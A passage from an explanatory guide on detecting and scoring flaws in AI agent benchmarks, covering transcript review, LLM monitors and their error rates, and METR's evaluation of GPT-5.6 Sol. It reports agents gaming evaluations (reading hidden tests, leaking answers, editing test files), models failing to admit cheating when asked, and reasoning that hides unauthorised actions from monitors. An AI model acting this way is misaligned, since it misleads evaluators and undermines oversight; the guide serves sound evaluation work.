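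The prompt should describe the network accurately and state which systems are in scope. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Before each run, testers should check again that nobody has registered the invented companies' web addresses, or they can use addresses ending in .test, which nobody can register on the public internet.

Finally, the tester saves the configuration of every run. SC Media's commentary recommends this because a tester may find a fault months later and need to know which runs it affected. Anthropic's oldest incident was about three months old when the company started looking.

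## Reviewing transcripts after the run

A grade records whether an agent passed, but not how. One task in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, required the agent to run three programs in order and then report the labels of two lines on the resulting graph. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the plotting program's code and reported them without running any of the three programs. An agent that did all the work would have submitted the same labels, so checking the final answer could not reveal the shortcut. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found it by having language models search the transcripts and then checking the results themselves.

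Few testers can read every transcript. In 2025, AISI published a review of 6,390 attempts at its own hacking tasks. Many of those transcripts were longer than 10,000 words, which is about 40 minutes of reading. Testers therefore read a selection and use language models to search the rest.

### Which transcripts to read first

Surprising passes are a good place to start. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a joint guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, suggests looking at agents that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones. CVE-Bench's developers found a faulty grader this way when GPT-4o, a relatively weak model, kept succeeding at a complex attack.

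The guide also recommends reading successes that took suspiciously few steps. In AISI's review, runs with fewer than 100 messages tended to be successes, because an agent stops once it has found the flag. A short success is therefore suspicious mainly when other agents needed far longer on the same task. AISI also looked for runs in which the model had sent fewer than two messages, which would have meant a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none.

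The most informative failures are on tasks that every model fails. If several agents stop at the same error, or submit similar work that the grader rejects, the task is probably faulty. The two polyglot tasks in Terminal-Bench, whose tests rejected nearly every valid solution, would have stood out this way.

When a score changes suddenly, the tester can compare transcripts from before and after on the tasks whose results changed. When Poolside saw a 20-point gain over a weekend, the transcripts showed the agent openly searching for the fix.

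A random sample is still useful, because targeted reading tends to find only the faults the tester expected. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 transcripts without a fault are enough to rule out a fault rate above 5%, if human readers notice 80% of the faults. But CAISI found successful cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench runs, and ruling out a rate that low would take about 1,250 transcripts by the same formula. Rare faults therefore call for a search of all the transcripts.

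### CAISI's review procedure

CAISI had too many old transcripts to read by hand, so it built a tool in which language models review them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) and its notes on practice describe the procedure:

1. CAISI writes a rubric for each benchmark. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and has an "other" category for anything unexpected.
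2. Three reviewer models receive the rubric, the transcript, the original grade and the intended solution, such as the developers' patch or a competition write-up.
3. Each reviewer model reports which categories apply. For each one, it gives its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It adds an "unintended solution" flag if the cheating led directly to a pass.
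4. The tool averages the three confidence scores. CAISI's published results count only detections with an average of at least 5.
5. People check the detections, and CAISI revises the rubric where the reviewer models were wrong or disagreed.

CAISI added several of these parts after early versions made mistakes. The reviewer models had trouble determining from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the grade. They also flagged legitimate solutions to capture-the-flag tasks, where organisers hide flags in many different ways. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution.

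CAISI recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much. An early version might flag every internet search, or every pass that differs from the intended solution. People can discard the false alarms and tighten the rubric, but they may not notice a type of cheating that the reviewers never flag. CAISI also keeps the human judgements so it can test later versions against them.

According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, several of these practices went into the joint guide. The guide's seven steps are to define the purpose of the analysis, organise the transcripts, read some of them, narrow the question to signals a program can detect, build an automated reviewer, validate it and use the results.

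The guide gives the most detail on building and validating the reviewer. It recommends asking the reviewer model to explain its judgement before giving a score, and to cite the passage it relies on, because models sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. People should then label a sample of runs without seeing the model's verdicts, including runs the model did not flag, to find out how much it misses. Testers should repeat the validation whenever they change the reviewer model.

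Checking a detection is slow when the run is long. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns a transcript into a report on what the agent did at each stage, with links to the original messages, so a person can go straight to the relevant part.

### Attempted and successful cheating

The "unintended solution" flag separates cheating that earned a pass from cheating that failed. CAISI found failed cheating much more often. On CVE-Bench, for instance, the agent receives a copy of the target's source code to study. Seven models removed the protections from that copy, apparently to weaken the real server, but the edits could not affect it.

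Only successful cheating raises a score, but testers can learn from failed attempts which shortcuts agents are looking for. Some attempts fail only because of one safeguard. For example, the agents that edited tests in SWE-bench Verified could have passed if the harness had not restored the test files. A later model may also succeed where an earlier one failed, as when GPT-5 found Cybench flags online more often than o3 did.

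Under CAISI's definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or having reason to know better. This definition is appropriate for deciding whether a score is valid, but a count of runs with cheating does not measure how often a model knowingly breaks rules.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 runs include 10 false passes, and that a reviewer model catches 90% of false passes and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs. It correctly flags 9 runs and wrongly flags about 20 (2% of 990). Fewer than a third of its flags are correct, even though it is wrong about few runs overall, because the other runs outnumber false passes 99 to 1. Counting all 29 flagged runs as false passes would give a rate nearly three times the true one.

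The reviewer is still very useful, because a person can check 29 transcripts instead of 1,000. But real reviewers can be much less accurate than this one. Mohl and colleagues tested reviewer models on several benchmarks and compared their verdicts with human judgements. The right-hand column below applies the rates they measured for GPT-5.4, when it looked for leaked answers, to the same 1,000 runs:

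| | Illustration | With GPT-5.4's measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real cases caught | 90% | 70% |
| Share of other runs wrongly flagged | 2% | 16% |
| Correct flags | 9 | 7 |
| False alarms | about 20 | about 158 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 4% |

In the study, 39% of GPT-5.4's flags were correct, because leaked answers were more common there than in the example. The measured rates may overstate the models' accuracy, because the human judges could see the models' verdicts. The joint guide advises against this because it may bias judges towards agreement.

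Mohl and colleagues used the same instructions for every benchmark, which caused many of the false alarms. The reviewer models flagged almost every CVE-Bench run, probably because searching for hidden information is part of the task. GPT-5.4 also wrongly flagged the customer conversations in tau2-bench as leaks. CAISI's separate rubrics are meant to prevent such mistakes, but CAISI reports no error rates that allow a direct comparison.

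Combining two reviewer models reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When Mohl and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rounded down, the pair flagged only 4% of sound runs but caught only 39% of the leaks. Counting a flag from either model caught 75% of the leaks but wrongly flagged 20% of sound runs. A tester looking only for false passes can reduce false alarms without losing any real cases by leaving out the failed runs. If half of the 1,000 runs in the example had failed, this would cut the false alarms from 20 to 10.

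Finding what the reviewer missed is harder. In the example, one false pass remains among 971 unflagged runs. If a person reads 100 of those runs and finds no false passes, the other 871 could still contain more than 25, at 95% confidence. A sample of this size can reveal a common type of cheating that the reviewer misses, but it can't show that the reviewer has found nearly all the rare cases.

### AISI's study of five models

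In July 2026, AISI published a study of how often models try to cheat on its hacking tasks. It ran five models 475 times each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The share of runs with detected cheating attempts ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 runs) for GPT-5.4.

AISI used a language model, which it calls a monitor, to review the reasoning and actions in each run. The monitor labelled individual actions as well as whole runs. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how much the monitor missed, AISI tested it on examples of cheating that people had already found.

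This test probably makes the monitor look better than it is, because the cheating that people notice tends to be obvious. AISI's post does not include the resulting estimate. If, for example, the monitor missed a fifth of GPT-5.4's attempts and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 17.6% instead of 14.1%.

AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. But a detected rate is below the true rate only if the monitor's misses outnumber its false alarms. In the 1,000-run example, the reviewer missed one case and raised 20 false alarms, so its unchecked rate was far too high. False alarms are a smaller problem for AISI because cheating attempts were much more common in its runs than false passes are in the example. Still, the safest lower bound counts only cases a person has confirmed, which is how CAISI produced its figures for successful cheating.

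Missed cases can also distort comparisons between models. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor may have had less evidence for them than for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4 still had the highest detected rate. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that the details of each model's training matter more.

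### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts and called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, which AISI says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

An admission from a model can point the tester to a particular action, but a denial is weak evidence that the run was clean. This is true even if the model is perfectly honest, because under CAISI's definition a pass can be invalid due to a mistake in the task that the model had no way to recognise.

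A model's written reasoning has similar limits. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it adjusts how much reasoning it produces for each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. Some models cheated even when their reasoning addressed the rules. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning considered whether using a particular interface would break the rules, but the model then chose a different action that was also prohibited.

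Tool calls are better evidence than reasoning because they record what the agent did. A reviewer would have needed to see the commands as well as the reasoning to have a chance of catching most of Opus 4.7's attempts.

Reviewing transcripts after a run cannot prevent harm during it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions against real people, the institute added monitoring that works during tests.

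### AISI's claim that no false passes remain

AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating went undetected in those results.

The manual review gives good reason to think that cheating has not greatly inflated AISI's scores, and it gives AISI a second chance to catch what the monitor missed. But reviewers make mistakes too, especially with long transcripts full of code. Mohl and colleagues assume that human readers catch 80% of false passes. At that rate, if a set of results contains ten false passes, reviewers have only an 11% chance of catching them all (0.8¹⁰). Adding a monitor improves the odds, though perhaps not by much, because a well-hidden shortcut is hard for both reviewers and monitors to notice.

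In its post, AISI does not say how many transcripts its staff read or how often they catch known cases. It could measure that detection rate by adding transcripts with known false passes to the normal workload and counting how many the reviewers find. AISI acknowledges that its methods may become less effective as models improve, and cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

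How much a few missed cases matter depends on the claim being made. Two false passes in 1,000 runs raise the overall score by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if both are on a task that no model had solved before, they could lead AISI to report a new ability that the model doesn't have. So reviewers should read every pass on the hardest tasks, however few flags the monitor raises.

### Patterns across many transcripts

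A reviewer that reads one transcript at a time can miss behaviour that looks suspicious only when it appears in many runs, such as the Pilot agent reading Terminal-Bench's hidden tests. Meerkat, a method that clusters transcripts to reveal such patterns, exposed this and other leaderboard cases.

*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a related method that needs no list of known ways to cheat. It compares groups of transcripts, such as those of different models on the same benchmark. The software splits each transcript into individual tool calls and summarises each call without the details of the task, so that looking up a fix in Django and looking up one in pytest produce similar summaries. It converts the summaries into numbers and plots them on a map, where similar actions lie close together, then finds the areas where one group's actions are more concentrated than another's. A person can then read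 the actions in those areas and decide whether they are legitimate.

The researchers tested Hodoscope without telling it what to look for. It found the leak in SWE-bench's commit history and forms of cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. Both were already known, so the test does not show how many unknown problems the method would find. The method also relies on differences between groups, so no group stands out if every model uses the same shortcut equally often. The tester then needs another comparison, such as the same model on a version of the task without the shortcut.

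### Broken tools, refusals and other lost runs

Transcript review can also reveal spurious failures. Dubois and colleagues suggest searching tool outputs for messages such as "command not found" and "permission denied", and for timeouts and cut-off results. They recommend dealing with problems in the environment before drawing conclusions about the agent.

An error message can appear even when the environment works as intended, because agents mistype commands and some tasks leave out software on purpose. In CORE-Bench, installing the required packages is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported set-up difficulties as defects. When Mohl and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to find tool failures across several benchmarks, only 16% of its flags were correct. For Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 12%, and it caught only 17% of the real cases. These estimates are rough because people confirmed only ten real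 cases, but they suggest that a reviewer looking for broken tools needs a description of what the environment should contain.

A successful run can reveal a fault that would make other agents fail. In one CVE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to send a secret file's contents to a server in a format that the prompt described ambiguously. Its first message used the wrong format, but the server replied that the upload had succeeded. Claude reread the instructions, tried another format and passed. An agent that trusted the server's reply might have stopped after the first message and failed, even though it had completed the attack. The human reviewers classed this as only a potential fault.

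Simple counts can reveal a serious problem. In its 2025 review, AISI plotted the lengths of its transcripts and noticed that about 30% of one model's runs were around 800 messages long. In those runs, 95% of the model's messages were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually entered in the tool for submitting flags. The model had used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A refusal is not a defect in the environment, but the grader had recorded these runs as ordinary failures, and AISI could not tell whether the model could do the tasks.

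A reviewer can also hide a defect, as an example in the joint guide shows. The guide's researchers built a reviewer to detect refusals on hacking tasks and found that some agents gave up, claiming that the task was unsolvable or that something was wrong with the container. They expanded the definition of an indirect refusal to include abandoning a task on the claim that it cannot be solved. But such a claim can be true, as it was of AISI's misconfigured task, so the tester should run the reference solution in the same environment before counting the run as a refusal.

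## Scoring and reporting runs affected by a defect

A tester who confirms that a defect affected some runs can count those runs as passes, count them as failures, discard them, or repair the environment and run the agent again. The first three options rest on different assumptions about what the agent would have done without the defect, and they can produce very different scores.

### A worked example

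Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. The grader accepts 40, but the agent used a shortcut in 10 of those. Another 5 runs crash.

| Treatment of the affected runs | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count shortcuts as passes | 40/100 = 40% | The agent would have passed all 10 without the shortcut |
| Count shortcuts as failures | 30/100 = 30% | It would have passed none of the 10 |
| Discard the shortcut runs | 30/90 = 33.3% | It would have passed the 10 as often as it passed the other 90 |
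| Discard the shortcut and crashed runs | 30/85 = 35.3% | It would have passed all 15 as often as it passed the other 85 |

The first three rows also count the crashed runs as failures, which assumes that they would have failed anyway. Without any of these assumptions, the tester knows only that the agent would have passed between 30 and 45 of the runs. The upper end is above 40 because the crashed runs might have passed too.

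The cause of a crash helps the tester decide how to score the run. An outage at the model provider is unrelated to the agent's performance, so discarding or repeating the run is fair. Running out of memory often results from the agent's own approach, and in Anthropic's experiment most runs killed for this reason would have failed anyway, so counting them as failures is more accurate.

For cheating, CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if they are rare. If rule-breaking is common across many tasks, it suggests adding a language-model judge to the grader that automatically fails any run that breaks a rule. In its new CVE-Bench prompt, CAISI warns agents that crashing the server with a generic attack will count as a failure. An agent that does so anyway has failed the task as set, even if it could have succeeded within the rules. But on a test of dangerous capabilities, counting the run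 as a failure can make the model look safer than it is, so the tester should report the higher figures as well.

### Why discarding runs can mislead

Discarding looks neutral, but it changes the mix of tasks if the affected runs cluster on hard ones. Suppose half the 100 runs were on easy tasks and half on hard tasks, and all the shortcuts and crashes were on the hard ones:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
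|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 50 |
| Passes without a shortcut | 28 | 2 |
| Shortcut passes and crashes | 0 | 15 |
| Pass rate after discarding | 28/50 = 56% | 2/35 = 5.7% |

The overall score after discarding runs is still 35.3%, but easy tasks now make up 50 of the 85 remaining runs. Restoring equal weight to easy and hard tasks lowers the score to 30.9%, the average of 56% and 5.7%. A tester can avoid this error by calculating a pass rate for each task and then averaging over tasks, but that doesn't work for a task that has lost all its runs.

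Even within one task, the discarded runs may differ from the others, because an agent that looks for the answer only when it is stuck mostly uses shortcuts in runs it would have failed. In the extreme case, an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks and cheats on the other 70, so discarding its cheating runs leaves 30 passes out of 30.

Dreadnode's Cybench study allows a comparison of these treatments on real runs, because Kouremetis and colleagues also repeated the tasks with a rule against cheating. They report scores both with cheated passes counted as passes and with them counted as failures. The two discard figures below follow from their counts for the runs without the rule, where agents cheated in 167 of 506 runs and passed 78 of those 167.

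| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Count cheated passes as passes | 41.5% |
| Count cheated passes as failures | 26.1% |
| Discard cheated passes only | 30.8% |
| Discard every run with a cheating attempt | 38.9% |
| Rerun with the standard rule | 36.0% |
| Rerun with the severe rule | 34.4% |

The reruns are the best available estimate of what the agents could do, though some agents still cheated and those runs count as failures. Compared with the reruns, counting cheated passes as failures gave a score 8 to 10 points too low, while discarding every run in which an agent tried to cheat gave one 3 to 5 points too high. But on the three hardest tasks, counting cheated passes as failures was almost exactly right, because agents hardly ever passed those tasks without cheating. The best treatment can therefore differ between tasks in the same benchmark.

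The table also shows that "discarded" is ambiguous. The result here differs by 8 points depending on whether testers drop only the cheated passes or the failed attempts too, so they have to report which they did.

### Repairing the environment and running again

Rerunning a task measures the result instead of assuming it, but the tester still has to choose which runs to repeat. If the tester repeats only passes, the score can fall but not rise, and the reverse is true for failures. It is safest to repeat every run on the affected tasks, including failures in which the agent may have spent its time looking for a shortcut. If that costs too much, replacing only the runs known to be affected is still better than counting them all as failures. Auditors used this method to calculate ForgeCode's lower score.

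Repeating crashed runs until one finishes can bias the results. If an agent sometimes chooses a method that exceeds the memory limit and sometimes one that stays within it, only the second method will appear in the results. Before repeating a run, the tester should decide whether the limit was a defect. If it was, the tester raises the limit and repeats the task. Otherwise, the crash counts as a failure.

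### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the choice of scoring rule changed one result more than twentyfold. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested the model on its own suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

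METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Its standard practice is to count cheating attempts as failures, but for this model it published three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
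| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that horizons on METR's original plot doubled every four months. At that rate, a 24-fold increase would take about a year and a half.

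The scoring choice also changes the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If the cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

#### Why the interval is so wide

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an agent's time horizon. METR runs the agent six times on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Finding it requires both tasks that the agent usually passes and longer tasks that it usually fails.

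According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. The crossing point then depended on extending the curve beyond most of the data, where a slightly flatter curve gives a far longer horizon. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

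The result also depends on METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. So few tasks take more than 16 hours that there is little evidence on whether the line stays straight beyond that point.

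Intervals can be wide without any cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and explains that an upper bound was hard to set because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is narrower than that when cheating counts as failure, but this does not make the 11.3-hour estimate more trustworthy. Counting cheating as failure adds failures on long tasks, which lower the curve. The interval is calculated as if those failures were certain, so it leaves out the uncertainty about whether the model could have done the tasks honestly.

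The 11.3-hour figure is not a guaranteed minimum either, because any cheating that METR misses still counts as success. METR searches for cheating with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is weaker than METR's own measurement would have been, because the scores come from the model's developer and any one model can depart from a trend. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

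#### METR's later results

In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in an evaluation it called preliminary. The five tasks included a low-budget version of a contest in training a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of results for public models. Newsroom America reports that the updated plot adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

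Adding longer tasks should narrow the intervals for strong models, as long as the models fail some of those tasks. Evaluators would still have to decide how to count cheating, and each new task may contain shortcuts.

#### Trends and comparisons between models

Discarding data raises a similar problem in METR's human times, which average only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A bias that multiplies every model's horizon by about the same factor barely changes the doubling time.

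Some models cheat more than others, so the choice of scoring rule can change a trend or ranking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often models exploited the scoring in 25 test scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates on an ordinary benchmark may be quite different, but if the gap between two models were close to this size, changing the scoring rule could reverse their order.

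### What to disclose

A reader can judge how much defects might have changed a score if the tester publishes the following:

| Disclosure | What the reader can work out |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version and any local repairs | Which other scores are comparable |
| Tasks excluded, with reasons | The largest effect the exclusions could have had |
| Time, memory and processor limits, and how the harness enforces them | Whether agents faced the same constraints |
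| Network access, including allowed sites | Whether agents could have looked up answers |
| Number of runs per task | How much of a difference could be chance |
| Error rate, by cause | How far crashes could have lowered the score |
| Share of transcripts reviewed, and the method | How many false passes may remain |
| Score under each scoring rule | Whether the conclusion depends on the rule |

Testers often omit details of their test setup. CAISI had to read transcripts posted by other evaluators to discover that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI was running it with access. The benchmark's documentation didn't make clear which setting was preferred. CAISI therefore asks benchmark developers to specify what agents may use and which rules belong in the prompt.

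Resource limits need more than a number, because two testers can enforce the same figure differently, as Anthropic and the Terminal-Bench leaderboard did.

The headline result should report crashed and unfinished runs. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the older GPT-6 Astra "solved every run it finished" on AISI's simulated company network. Leaving out the other runs is fair if a server fault ended them, but they were failures if the model ran out of time. The newer model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so its result doesn't depend on how unfinished runs are counted.

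For the worked example, the headline could be "30% with shortcuts counted as failures, 40% with them counted as passes; 5 of 100 runs crashed". If the tester also labels every run as a clean pass, shortcut pass, failure or crash, for example, and publishes the labels, readers can apply any scoring rule they prefer. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code.

Full transcripts let outsiders check the labels too. CAISI recommends sharing them, or at least those for a representative subset of tasks if the rest must stay private. A tester who can't share any can still describe the configuration and how the transcripts were reviewed.

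### Version numbers that say what to rerun

Repairing a benchmark makes new scores better and old ones harder to compare. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now use a three-part version number to indicate what each change requires:

- A change to the first number means rerun, because the maintainers have altered something agents work with, such as the tasks, prompts, tools or resources.
- A change to the second means regrade, because only the grader has changed.
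- A change to the third means reuse the old results, because the change should not affect them. Examples are new documentation, a more reliable reference solution, or fixing a package at one version.

Regrading takes fewer resources than rerunning, but it works only if the tester saved everything the grader needs. For some Terminal-Bench tasks, that could be a whole configured machine. Regrading also doesn't change what the agent did, so an agent that stopped early because the old grader was easy to exploit gets no chance to complete the task.

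The third category also has a weakness. When a tester pins a package's version, results from before the package changed remain valid, but runs made between the change and the pinning may have failed because of the change, so the tester should repeat them.

Removing tasks changes scores even when there are good reasons to remove them. For version 4.0, the maintainers dropped two tasks that all the latest models solved in every attempt, two that models refused, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. On a benchmark of 74 tasks, an agent that solves 37 scores 50%. Removing two tasks that every agent solves lowers the same agent's score to 48.6% (35 of 72), and removing two that no agent solves raises it to 51.4% (37 of 72).

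Nor can a reader convert old scores by adding a fixed number of points. If a repair removed both kinds of error entirely, the error model gives the new score p in terms of the old score s:

p = (s − g)/(1 − f − g)

If f is 6% and g is 4%, an old score of 6% becomes 2.2%, 49% becomes 50%, and 89.5% becomes 95%. But f and g differ between agents, so two agents with the same old score can have different new ones. The reliable way to relate scores from two versions is to run several agents on both, as Buchanan and colleagues did with 19 agents on Terminal-Bench.

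METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models when it moved to version 1.1 of its task suite. For the new version, it changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, had errors in their graders or were easy to exploit. It also increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Each model's estimate changed somewhat. METR still shows the version 1.0 results separately, and it keeps a dated list of updates, which includes a March 2026 correction to its statistical method.

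### Correcting old leaderboard entries

Correcting an old entry depends on what its submitter kept. Saved outputs let the maintainers regrade the entry, and transcripts let them identify the affected runs and show the score under each rule. SWE-bench's public repository holds logs and transcripts for leaderboard submissions, and CAISI notes that this allowed users to assess how the leak in the commit history had affected earlier results.

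Replacing affected runs requires the same model and scaffold, which the developer may have withdrawn or changed. In that case, the maintainers can move the entry to a table for the old version and state which defect may have affected it. Deleting the entry would hide the error from anyone who has already cited the score. If the submitter kept neither outputs nor transcripts, the maintainers can only add a warning beside the old score.

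Terminal-Bench relies on grants from AI developers and other organisations to pay for rerunning its whole leaderboard. Its maintainers argue that continual repair is still better than building new benchmarks from scratch. They can limit the cost by grouping changes that require a rerun into occasional major versions, while releasing grader fixes as soon as they are ready.

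## How often published results were distorted, and in which direction

Most documented corrections to agent scores are between about 4 and 20 points, some upward and some downward. They come mainly from audits done where a problem seemed likely, so they do not show how far off a typical score is, or whether it is more likely to be too high or too low.

### Flawed benchmarks, flawed tasks, affected runs and changed scores

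Four figures are easy to confuse: the share of benchmarks with a flaw, the share of tasks with a flaw, the share of runs the flaw affected, and the change in the published score. They can differ widely, as they did when SWE-bench Verified's commit history exposed fixes throughout the benchmark. By one count, IQuest-Coder searched for those fixes in only a quarter of its runs, and its corrected score was only 5 points lower.

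A flawed benchmark can also produce a sound score. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, agents could cheat on the official versions of all four agent benchmarks that Poolside used, through leaked history or web searches. Poolside removed the history from its copies, then checked its runs with a language model and by hand, and found no significant cheating.

In the ABA audit, Wang and colleagues found major faults in 20.6% of tasks from agent and tool-use benchmarks. Another 20.3% had only minor faults, so the share of flawed tasks rises to 41% if those are counted. Neither figure measures how much correcting the faults would change any score.

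### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist survey

Zhu and colleagues started with a list of 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers used or that had won awards at academic conferences. From the open-source ones they chose ten, favouring popular benchmarks and covering every type of ability on the list. The ten include SWE-bench, Cybench, tau-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. They gave each benchmark one point for every item it satisfied on their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found.

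Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity because they contained shortcuts or impossible tasks. Seven failed on outcome validity because a positive grade did not reliably mean the agent had done the task. The developers of eight had not acknowledged weaknesses in the benchmark's design or implementation.

The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, and even if they were, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 35% to 93%. But developers quote benchmarks like these when they announce a model, so their flaws matter more than those of an obscure test.

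The survey is often quoted for finding that flaws can cause relative errors of up to 100%. The do-nothing agent that scored 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks and the exploit that scored 100% on SWE-Lancer both fit that figure, because their entire scores were undeserved. Neither case shows that a real agent's published score was wrong by that much.

Zhu and colleagues also found a large error that made scores too low. In OSWorld's Chrome section, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions since the benchmark's release. They estimate that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. The real effect was probably smaller, because 13 tasks are 28% of the section and the agent would have had to pass all of them if they had worked.

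### HackDetect's audit of 2,385 transcripts

Shao and colleagues, at Tencent and two universities, examined individual runs using a procedure called HackDetect. It first selects suspicious passages from a run's transcript. A language model then checks each passage alongside the task's rules, the submitted work and the grader's output. A run counts as positive only if these records show that the agent got credit it didn't earn, so a run in which the agent reads a hidden file but doesn't use it is not counted.

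The researchers audited transcripts from 15 benchmarks, one of them in two versions. They found 431 positive runs, or 18%, but the rate varied enormously between groups:

| Group of transcripts | Audited | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science (passing runs only) | 494 | 331 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 | 66.7% |
| Five groups preselected as suspicious | 478 | 55 | 11.5% |
| The other nine groups | 1,377 | 21 | 1.5% |

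Three quarters of the positive runs come from Frontier Science, where agents often found the scientific paper behind a question and copied its solution. Positive runs made up 67% of passing runs and 34% of all 960 runs by GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. This may be an undercount, because in a sample of 53 transcripts HackDetect found 29 of the 38 copied solutions that people identified, with two false alarms.

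The low rate in the last row is also hard to verify, because 981 of the transcripts come from Tencent's internal tests, which outsiders cannot inspect. The rate among the other 396 was 4.5%.

To measure the effect on scores, Shao and colleagues subtract the score an agent gets without the shortcut from the score it gets with it. They call the difference G, the mislead gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

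They could calculate G in five cases, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- 1.00 for WildClawBench, where an empty submission received full marks
- 0.86 and 0.84 for two faults that the developers of EdgeBench reported from building their benchmark
- 0.62 for a test of causal reasoning, where the order of the variables gave away which ones were causes
- 0.45 for Frontier Science

These gaps are for particular cases, and a benchmark's overall score changes much less. If one task out of 100 has a gap of 1.00, the benchmark score is one point too high. The researchers built the causal-reasoning case themselves as a probe. The Frontier Science figure is the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). Agents that found the paper may also have done more work in other ways, so copying may not explain the whole gap.

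HackDetect looks only for undeserved credit. It would not notice a benchmark that was rejecting correct work.

### A leaderboard that did not grade half the runs

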